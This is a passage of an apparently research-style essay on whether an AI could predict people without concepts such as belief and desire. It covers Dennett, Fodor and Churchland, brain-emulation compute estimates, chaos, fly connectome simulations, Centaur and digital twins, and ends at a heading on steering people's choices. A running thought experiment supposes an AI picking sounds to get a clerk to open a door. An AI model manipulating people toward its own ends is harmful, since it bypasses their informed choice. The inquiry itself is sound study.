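Fodor concludes that special sciences, such as economics and psychology, exist because of how the world is structured, not because particles are too small to see. If he is right, the Martians could predict every payment without being able to state any law of economics.

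Philosophers have continued to dispute this. Loewer (2009) took the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question Fodor asked when defending his view against Jaegwon Kim. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, argues that if very different kinds of machinery can produce the states that psychological terms name, no single science can cover them all, and human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences. In that case, a predictor could master human psychology without a concept of belief that also applied to itself.

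### Could folk psychology be the wrong pattern?

Dennett and Fodor both assume that the Martians would be missing something worth having. The philosopher Paul Churchland is less sure. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argues that folk psychology is a theory and may well be false. Its laws are so familiar that people rarely notice them. For example, someone who fears that something will happen wants it not to happen. Eliminative materialism is the view that a finished neuroscience will replace this theory altogether, including its concepts of belief and desire.

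Churchland grants that people predict one another remarkably well, but he complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. In his view, it has barely improved since Sophocles and now covers less, since people no longer explain the wind and the sea by saying they are angry. He adds that it has no clear connection with physics, chemistry and biology, which fit together well.

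He parodies the argument that the same belief can take many physical forms. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. Once chemists had a better theory, a stubborn alchemist could have protested that "ensouled by mercury" only named an abstract state, shared by anything that shone, melted when heated and so on, whatever its chemistry. This would have protected the alchemists' terrible theory from any discovery. So even if countless brain states can count as the same belief, that doesn't make belief a good category.

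In one of several replacements Churchland imagines, neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a set of solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of one of these shapes, like a shadow on a wall. The theory predicts behaviour very well without mentioning beliefs.

In another scenario, people wear implants that connect their brains directly. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Even at one bit a second each, they would carry 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People connected this way might give up sentences entirely and understand one another without attributing beliefs.

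Critics often object that eliminative materialism refutes itself, because it denies that beliefs exist, yet nobody can assert it without believing it. Churchland replies that a seventeenth-century thinker could have defended "vital spirit", the substance supposed to make things alive, in the same way. The thinker could have argued that anyone who denied its existence would have to be dead, and so could not be making a meaningful claim.

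Dennett thinks a replacement for folk psychology is possible but would happily bet against it. He thinks neuroscience is bound to explain some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but few people will want to switch if its descriptions are nearly as long as a full list of the details. This argument is good for human users but weaker for a machine that could handle descriptions much too long for a person. A machine that discovered something like Churchland's shapes would predict people without simulating particles or using human categories.

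### Missing a pattern, or not having looked

The Martians in Dennett's story only calculate what will actually happen, but they could also run their simulation from different starting conditions. They could copy the simulated broker, change how his fingers move, replace the call with a letter or put someone else in his chair, and check each time whether the same ink marks appear on the tape. Sorting these runs by their results would give them the group of interchangeable orders that Dennett accused them of missing. They could test Mrs. Gardner's call the same way. If they block a road, the car will probably take another and still arrive, but if they garble the request for wine, there will probably be no bottle.

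To do this, the Martians must decide what counts as the same result. No two of these runs would end in the same microstate, because even a different tone of voice leaves the air molecules in different places. In Dennett's story, the Martians can group the runs by the ink marks, which they already predict and can compare physically. A different comparison would produce different groups. If they compared only how much the broker's call warmed the air in his office, an order for shares might fall into the same group as an order for pizza.

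Having a collection of sorted cases is also different from having a short rule that sorts them. In Dennett's fable *Two Black Boxes* (1992), two boxes are joined by a wire. Whenever scientists press button *a* on the first box, a red light flashes on the second, and whenever they press *b*, a green light flashes. After billions of trials without an exception, they still want to know why. In jacktlab's retelling in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, every press sends a string of 10,000 bits, the strings vary, and the scientists can also send their own. The first box turns out to send a true English sentence for *a* and a false one for *b*. The second box translates the sentence, checks it against its own store of facts, and flashes red if it is true and green if it is false.

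Scientists who could simulate the boxes could find out what any particular string would do. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a list of results would be far longer than the rule that true sentences turn on the red light. The second box sorts the strings with a limited amount of machinery, though, and a simulation that copies the machinery can sort them too. Similarly, the Martians can simulate the stockbroker's colleagues to find out what counts as an order for 500 shares without ever working out the rule.

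### What would an AI have reason to use?

Dennett's argument is about which patterns exist in human behaviour, so it doesn't answer Wentworth's point that an AI with unlimited computing power would have no reason to look for them. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett himself says that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance. However, predicting from the physical stance usually requires too much computation to be practical.

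An AI that could not do that much computation might gain as much from some other pattern as from folk psychology. Whether the need to save computation pushes real systems towards human categories in particular is a further question. Dennett's discussion of brains in *True Believers* leaves both possibilities open. He has no doubt that talk of beliefs captures a real pattern in what people do, but he is less certain that a similar pattern inside the brain produces it. He thinks the brain must use some compact and flexible system of representation, because otherwise the machinery needed for each new ability would soon become unmanageable. Human language is the only model anyone has of such a system, so he expects that people think in some form of inner language. But he warns that this is a guess based on a lack of alternatives.

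The same caution applies when people take the intentional stance towards an AI. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, which both act like a person named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally runs a quite different program that produces the same actions. Anyone who credits the robots with Mary's beliefs and desires will predict both equally well. So if people can predict an AI by assuming that it understands consent, they have learned something real about its behaviour, but not whether its reasoning uses the concept. The only outward clues that Sally's program differs from Mary's processes might be her response times and mistakes.

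## Could any real machine predict a person from physics?

Wentworth's quantum-field AI and Dennett's Martians are assumed to have unlimited computing power and a good estimate of where every particle is. Wentworth conceded that real systems have nothing like this capacity. How far they fall short depends on how much detail a prediction needs. Most published estimates come from research on brain emulation, which aims to copy a brain in software so closely that the copy behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons.

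### Simulating every molecule

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power that a human brain would require at several levels of detail. At one level, the simulation follows every molecule. They assumed 10²⁵ molecules, 1,000 arithmetical operations to update each one, and 10¹⁵ updates for every second of the brain's life. The steps have to be that short because the fastest bonds between atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). One second of brain activity therefore takes:

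10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴³ operations

A simulation that followed individual atoms would need about ten times as many.

In *Largest AI Data Center*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that on 31 March 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision common in AI, so together these chips could do about 2 × 10²² a second. They would need 16 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe, to simulate one second of one brain.

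Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the whole stock could simulate one brain in real time after about 43 years. But it would need more electricity than the world could supply long before then. The stock in January 2026 already needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At the same efficiency, the 10⁴³ operations a second needed to simulate the brain would take the power output of about 17,000 suns.

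Memory would also be a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 31 bytes per molecule for its type, position, velocity and internal state, a total of about 3 × 10²⁶ bytes. That is about 19,000 times the world's digital storage in 2025, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts at around 16 zettabytes (1.6 × 10²² bytes).

Scientists do simulate molecules this way, but only in small numbers and for very short times. Most runs cover nanoseconds or less, and the longest reach a few microseconds. An ion channel, a protein pore that lets charged particles through a nerve cell's membrane, can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one neuron at this level for a useful length of time.

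### Why exact quantum simulation is harder still

These simulations treat molecules as ordinary objects with definite positions and velocities. An exact quantum simulation needs far more computing resources. A computer can describe 50 ordinary switches with 50 entries, each on or off. But 50 quantum switches, or qubits, can be in a blend of every combination of on and off at once. The computer then has to store a number for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations, and each additional qubit doubles that total.

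*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) reports the first simulation of 50 qubits. At standard precision, the list of numbers would have filled 16,384 tebibytes, eight times the memory the team could use on 16,384 chips of the JUPITER supercomputer. They made it fit by compressing each number from 16 bytes to two. If all 20.2 million H100-equivalents had 80 gigabytes of memory each, as a real H100 does, the same compression would let them hold the list for 59 qubits. A list for 300 qubits would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

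The lists can be much smaller when particles are only weakly entangled (roughly, when each can nearly be described on its own). A quantum computer could also avoid the doubling by representing quantum particles with quantum parts of its own, though it might need an enormous number of them. Sandberg and Bostrom left the requirements for a quantum-level simulation open. They suspected that the main obstacle might be the limits quantum physics places on scanning a brain, rather than the hardware to run the simulation.

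### Measuring a living brain

To start a molecular simulation of the clerk, someone would have to find out the type, position and velocity of every molecule in her brain. Quantum physics doesn't allow exact values for both position and velocity, but existing instruments are far less precise than that limit allows.

The most detailed brain maps come from dead tissue, which researchers preserve with chemicals, cut into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in them, and people had fully checked 104 neurons. A map of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up at least 2 zettabytes. A cube 10 nanometres wide could hold about 33,000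 water molecules, so even this map would be far too coarse for a molecular simulation, and it would record no motion.

Measurements in living people are much sparser. During brain surgery, researchers have recorded about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Scanners outside the skull cover the whole brain but can't distinguish individual neurons. The best recordings in mice cover about a million of the animal's 70 million neurons, while those in young zebrafish, which are transparent, cover about 80 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mammal brains to remain difficult to record because tissue scatters light, which limits detailed imaging to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres.

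Maps of dead brains are getting cheaper much faster. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for people to check the traced neurons. It now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of better methods for enlarging and labelling tissue and AI that does the checking. Its author expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades. Such a simulation would still not show an AI outside the office what the living clerk's neurons are doing now. Her microstate also wouldn't include the text her colleague is about to send, so a longer forecast would have to cover her surroundings too.

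### How small errors grow

Even very precise measurements would go out of date quickly if the system were chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) calculated this for a pinball machine, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. If the initial error is e₀, the error after n bounces is:

eₙ = e₀ × 5ⁿ

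Suppose the initial error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and grows fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is roughly the width of a disk, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625.

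In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson apply such limits to any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics, however much computing power it has. But according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), both chaotic and non-chaotic processes occur in people at every scale, and some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision. They also point out that brains work despite a lot of internal noise. A simulation whose errors were smaller than that noise would give a possible future for the brain, though not necessarily the one that happens.

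### Does a planner need an exact forecast?

An AI that wants the door open doesn't need to know how every molecule will move. One commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* noted that people forecast the weather but also prepare for whatever comes, and that good pinball players keep the ball where they can control it. The commenter saw intelligence as the ability to make wanted outcomes more probable. Another commenter, on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that Heninger had shown that the ball is unpredictable, but not that a player's skill is limited. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit an AI's abilities, but not that it would stop the AI from outsmarting humanity.

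Wentworth's AI already averages over many possible microstates, which is a good answer to the problem of chaos because some actions work in nearly all of them. In the nine-cell example, the long tone opens the door whatever state the clerk's brain is in. A real AI could also listen for her reaction and try again, so it might only need to predict a few seconds ahead.

However, averaging requires more computation. An AI that estimates a probability from n simulated futures has a typical error of up to 0.5/√n. To reduce that to one percentage point, it needs 2,500 runs for every sound it considers, and each run is a full molecular simulation.

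The AI also needs plausible starting points for those runs: microstates that fit what it knows about the clerk, such as that she speaks English and expects someone at ten. It doesn't have to know her actual microstate. Molecules placed at random would make a warm fluid rather than a brain. To generate suitable brains, the AI would almost certainly need a coarser description of how brains are organised, and it could then avoid most of the computation by simulating at that level.

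### From molecules to neurons and brain regions

A coarser simulation can be accurate if the small details affect the larger behaviour only through a few summary quantities. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, since someone can predict what a program will do from its bits without tracking the electric currents in the chips, but turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Brain emulation depends on finding a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, at which scale separation holds.

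Here are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain in real time, with the hardware each would take by Epoch AI's count for March 2026:

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 H100 |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 H100s |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10²² | Half the world's AI chips |
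| The same, plus chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 500 times the world's AI chips |
| Location and state of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 50 million times |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²⁰ times |

Most participants in their 2007 workshop expected emulation to require something between the second and fourth rows. AI Impacts (2015) found estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

Zanichelli and colleagues don't settle on one figure either, because nobody knows which biological details matter. Using two fairly simple kinds of neuron model, they calculate that a single modern chip could simulate a fly's brain and a small cluster could simulate a mouse's. A human brain would need a machine like xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. This is far below Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²², partly because even the more complex of the two models divides each neuron into only five parts, while Sandberg and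 Bostrom allowed about 10,000. The two models omit the lasting changes in connections that let a brain form new memories. In practice, moving data between chips may slow a simulation more than the arithmetic does.

The 2025 report describes how Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from brain scans, because no map of the actual wiring exists, and tuned the model to scans taken while people judged images. When they trained it to predict people's emotional ratings of the images, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. The model made these predictions without representing what people believed, but it relied on scans from the same kind of task.

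Models of whole brain regions need less computing power and less data. They replace thousands or millions of neurons with a few averages, such as how often the neurons in a region fire. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers find these models much easier to fit to a particular person than huge simulations of single neurons. That ease of fitting could matter more than biological detail for a machine that has to predict one clerk.

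### What simulated animal brains have predicted

The best evidence that a wiring map can predict behaviour comes from fruit flies. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections in a fly's brain. They adjusted a single number, the overall strength of the connections, so that activating sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then agreed with 91 per cent of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming. (Shiu is also an author of the 2025 report.)

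In October 2026, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*. They activated the neurons that carry commands from the brain and found that one, already known to trigger walking, produced the strongest leg rhythm. They traced the rhythm to a circuit of three neurons by removing parts of the simulated network.

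Work on zebrafish and mice has concentrated on predicting brain activity. For zebrafish, the ZAPBench benchmark tests whether models can use 10 seconds of recordings to forecast the next 30 seconds of activity in over 70,000 neurons. Simulations based on partial wiring maps have also reproduced the activity that helps the fish control their eyes. For mice, Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex, but no wiring map, to train a neural network that could predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos.

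Lifelike behaviour alone is weak evidence that a simulation is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to connect the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Such a model could predict ordinary walking, but not the effects of damaging a real fly's nerve, because its wiring comes from a worm.

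The same caution applies to popular demonstrations. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company released code for the brain, which was based on Shiu's model, but not for the new link to the body. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined later viral videos and found that most of the simulations with available code didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single track of the video game and couldn't play others.

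### Which physical models could a real AI use?

No machine that anyone knows how to build could predict people by simulating quantum fields, or even molecules, so an AI that does this is useful only as a limiting case.

Models of neurons or brain regions are more realistic. They don't have to represent beliefs, promises or consent, and some fit on existing computers. Their main limitation for now is data, since nobody can map how all of a living person's neurons connect or record more than a tiny fraction of them. An AI trying to predict the clerk could much more easily get records of what she and other people have done, and a model fitted to those records wouldn't need to describe her brain.

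## How well can behaviour be predicted without beliefs and desires?

Some of the most accurate models that psychologists and economists have fitted to records of people's choices contain no stated theory of why people made them. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which people pick gambles, press keys or answer surveys. Behaviour in these experiments is easier to predict than a clerk's working day, because each person has only a few options and many people face the same ones.

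### Networks fitted to choices

Hand-built theories used to predict choices better than neural networks did, mainly because data sets were small. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, each a pair of gambles. They trained networks on about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. Some of the networks had to follow the form of a classic theory. In expected utility theory, for example, the value of gamble A is:

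V(A) = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ is its probability, and u(xᵢ) is how much a person values that payoff. Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a subjective weight, because people often treat small chances as larger than they are. The networks learned the shapes of the value and weighting curves from the data. Another network, with no built-in theory, took in every payoff and probability and estimated the chance that people would choose A.

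| Model | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Network with no theory | 84.8% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |

The mixture in the last row switches between two value curves and two probability curves, depending on the gambles. It performed within a percentage point of the unconstrained network and needed less data. With only as much data as earlier studies had, hand-built theories still tended to predict best.

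Nobody gave the unconstrained network any human categories, but it may have arrived at something like the classic theories anyway. When Peterson and colleagues mapped its internal activity, the problems fell into clusters that matched the different curves the mixture applied to them, though the map doesn't show whether the network uses those theories. One of them, expected utility theory, is close to folk psychology in numerical form, since it multiplies how much someone wants an outcome by how likely it is.

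Smaller networks are easier to inspect. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice that were learning which of two options brought rewards. On each trial, the network receives the animal's last action, the state that followed and any reward. It then updates one to four internal numbers and gives the probability of each next action. These networks predicted the animals' choices more accurately than over 30 classical models did.

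The three human tasks each had between 918 and 1,961 participants, who made 150 to 200 choices each. The networks that best predicted people's choices needed 5 to 20 internal numbers, but even networks with 2 to 4 beat classical models of the same size.

These networks overtook the classical models only with 500 to 3,000 trials of data per subject. To reduce that requirement, the researchers trained a large network on data from all the subjects, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. For one mouse, this cut the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

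If a network has only one internal number, we can express its state as:

L = log(P(A₁) / P(A₂))

When L is 0, the two actions are equally likely. When L is 2, the mouse has an 88 per cent chance of choosing A₁. Each result moves L up or down. Ji-An and colleagues call L a preference, and a folk psychologist might say that it measures how much the mouse wants A₁. Although nobody supplied the category of desire, fitting the model produced a variable that helps predict choices as a desire would. But L is a very limited version of a desire, because it covers only two actions and can't combine with a new belief to produce a third.

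### A language model trained on experiments

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict behaviour across many kinds of experiment with one model. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They trained it on data from 90 per cent of the participants and kept the rest for testing.

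The researchers scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices. Centaur scored 0.44 on new participants. This is equivalent to giving the actual choice a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. Converted in the same way, the main results are:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Hand-built model |
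|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options, after training on two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training included no studies of logical reasoning. The researchers had no hand-built model to compare with Centaur for these problems.

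The hand-built models were at a disadvantage in these tests because Binz and his colleagues fitted one set of parameter values to everyone. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately and then predict that person's remaining choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

Whether Centaur predicts people without human categories is unclear. Its training on experiments rewarded only correct predictions of responses, which were often just key presses. But Llama, the language model it was built from, had already learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they and others want, think and promise. Even without the extra training, Llama predicted new participants almost as well as the hand-built models. The extra training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added only 0.15 per cent more.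 Centaur also reads the experiments in ordinary English, including stories about spaceships that travel to other planets in search of treasure.

Centaur might therefore predict a key press by representing what the participant wants and expects, or by using a statistical rule that involves neither. Its score would be the same either way. After training, its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, but that doesn't show which categories it uses.

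A fairer test would be to train two copies of the same network on the same choices, with only one copy having first been trained on other text. Binz and his colleagues suggest training new models from scratch on their data, but Centaur did not provide such a test.

### Does Centaur use the task or the pattern of key presses?

People often repeat their earlier choices, so a model can predict many choices without knowing what the choices are about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat hand-built models even when they removed the description of the task. In other tests, they removed the record of past choices, and Centaur did worse than the hand-built models.

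Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the hand-built models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of keys pressed, it still beat those models on two, but it did best on every task with the full text.

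Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. In one test, it kept predicting other keys after the instructions were changed to call for the letter J. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because Centaur is trained to predict what participants do. The transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, so a sudden switch to J would have been a bad prediction.

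A larger test suggests that the shortcut explains only some of the results. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained models smaller than Centaur on the same data, then removed information from 27 experiments in stages. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing, even though the text still included every past choice. Part of this fall could come from the masked text looking unlike anything in training, but the models clearly needed more than a record of past choices.

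Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than simulating a whole sequence. Namazova and her colleagues used a task with two options, one of which pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 trials, the odds swap. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials. But if it has to generate the whole sequence itself, it may keep choosing the same option long after the odds have changed.

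When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not do this, though Binz and colleagues had reported that it scored and explored about as people do in the same kind of task. These results matter for any AI that plans several steps ahead, because it has to base later predictions on its own earlier ones.

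Other critics focus on explanation. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further, arguing that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". This is a serious objection to Centaur as a psychological theory. But if "sans cognition" also described what happens inside the network, it would support the idea that an AI can predict people without human categories. Both criticisms show only that Centaur's developers proposed no mechanism, and training may still have produced one.

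Researchers have also extracted short theories from Centaur's predictions. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. Binz and his colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple verbal theory did not. They found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. A revised theory, which averages the number of good ratings with the reliability of the experts, fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

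*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of search. Language models proposed theories of how people make a similar choice between products and tested them only on choices simulated by Centaur. The researchers then compared the surviving theories with real people's choices in ten experiments. The best theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic rules and 0.018 for theories that the same system had found by testing people directly. At least for simple choices like these, a short, readable description can capture much of what a theory-free model has learned.

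### Predicting one particular person

A model can predict the behaviour of a crowd well but that of its individual members poorly. Researchers have tested this with digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

Early results looked good. In 2024 Park and colleagues built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that those twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. A second project, Twin-2K-500, used over 500 survey answers from each of more than 2,000 people. It reported 88 per cent on the same kind of measure, but its twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects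 seen in people.

Peng and his colleagues then invited the people from Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether a twin gives a high answer when its own human does:

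| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The question and over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins were therefore no more accurate than models that knew only facts such as age, income and religion. Their correlation was higher, but at 0.20 it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Even the twins' average answer to a question was typically about as far from the true average as the average from a poll of ten people would be. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes and were too rational.

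Later tests support the same conclusion. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling language models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. The further training that turns language models into helpful assistants made their predictions worse, especially in newer models.

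*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Most models gave answers close to the population average, which can produce a low error without capturing anything about the individual. GPT-4, by then an old model, was the clearest exception.

These twins are weak evidence about prediction without human categories, since their makers describe each person in exactly those terms. Actual behaviour may be a better guide to individuals. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several of 12 tasks, and trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The gains were small and depended on giving the model the right person's record. When the model predicted choices about risk or delay from an unrelated kind of task, it gave the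 actual choice a typical probability of 49 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Centaur and 48 per cent for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model. The researchers could read some of each person's tendencies from the new model's internal activity.

Savcisens and colleagues, in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), trained a network called life2vec on official records of about six million people in Denmark. The network processes jobs, changes in income and medical diagnoses much as a language model processes words. Without any record of what people believed or wanted, it predicted who would die within four years better than standard methods did. However, officials and doctors had already sorted people's lives into human categories, such as "job" and "diagnosis", when they made the records.

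Even detailed records may leave most of the differences between people's lives unexplained. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 American families and asked them to predict six outcomes for when the children were 15. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and only about a twentieth for outcomes such as eviction. They did little better than a simple model with four variables. The data included many survey answers, so a lack of human categories can't explain the poor results. Perhaps nobody had recorded the events that mattered, or perhaps much of what happened depended on chance.

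### What happens when circumstances change?

All these scores depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. Oh and Gobet's models performed almost equally well on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the gap between the best and worst of eight comparable models was almost nine times as wide as on the familiar kinds. Of all 14 models, only three beat the best language model not trained on behaviour. Oh and Gobet conclude that the range of experiments in the training data, not model size, limits performance.

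A theory can help predict behaviour in new situations if it describes something that stays the same across them. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) fitted economic theories of risk and two theory-free algorithms to people's choices in some sets of gambles, then tested them on others. The economic theories transferred more reliably. A later review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), reports that the algorithms did better within a single set, and that the theories had the advantage only when the new set contained different gambles.

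But a theory can also transfer badly. In Centaur's three-option test, the hand-built model used values fitted to a similar task with two options. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 38 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent from guessing. Centaur did much better, and Binz and colleagues later found that it also beat the original Llama on new tasks from their larger collection. Centaur started as a language model, so what it learned from text may be part of the reason.

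*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026), the newest direct comparison, separates the effects of theory and data more clearly. Its networks had no prior training on ordinary text. In one task, people see a few numbers produced by a hidden rule and judge which others the rule would produce. Shown 60, 80, 10 and 30, for example, most people would accept 20 but not 53.

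The researchers started with an existing theory of this task, which weighs 5,084 possible rules such as "even numbers" or "multiples of 10". They trained one network to imitate the theory and then adjusted it to people's answers for 178 sets of numbers. They trained a second network only on the answers. On 51 new sets, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's judgments. The network trained only on answers reached 0.54, and the network that started from the theory reached 0.81.

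The network trained only on behaviour also gave people's answers the lowest probability in all four tasks that Lake and colleagues studied. With limited data, then, it helped to start from categories like those people use, though these were rules about numbers and shapes, not beliefs or desires. The final network did better than the theory because it could depart from the theory when people did. For example, given the numbers 66 and 78, the theory favoured "multiples of 6", a rule that most people missed.

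Most of these changes, such as different gambles, a new story or one more option, are much milder than the text message warning the clerk that her caller is a salesman. The closest real cases to that message are new government policies. The 2025 review cites a study of conditional cash transfers, payments that families receive if, for example, they keep their children in school. In that study, economic models that represent how families make decisions gave better policy recommendations in new settings than theory-free methods did. Researchers need more evidence to know how widely this holds, according to the review.

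## Can a system influence people without a concept of a person?

In simple tasks, a system can steer people's choices using a model consisting of just a few numbers fitted to key presses. Systems can influence people much more broadly in open conversation, but only language models have done so.

### Steering choices through a model of key presses

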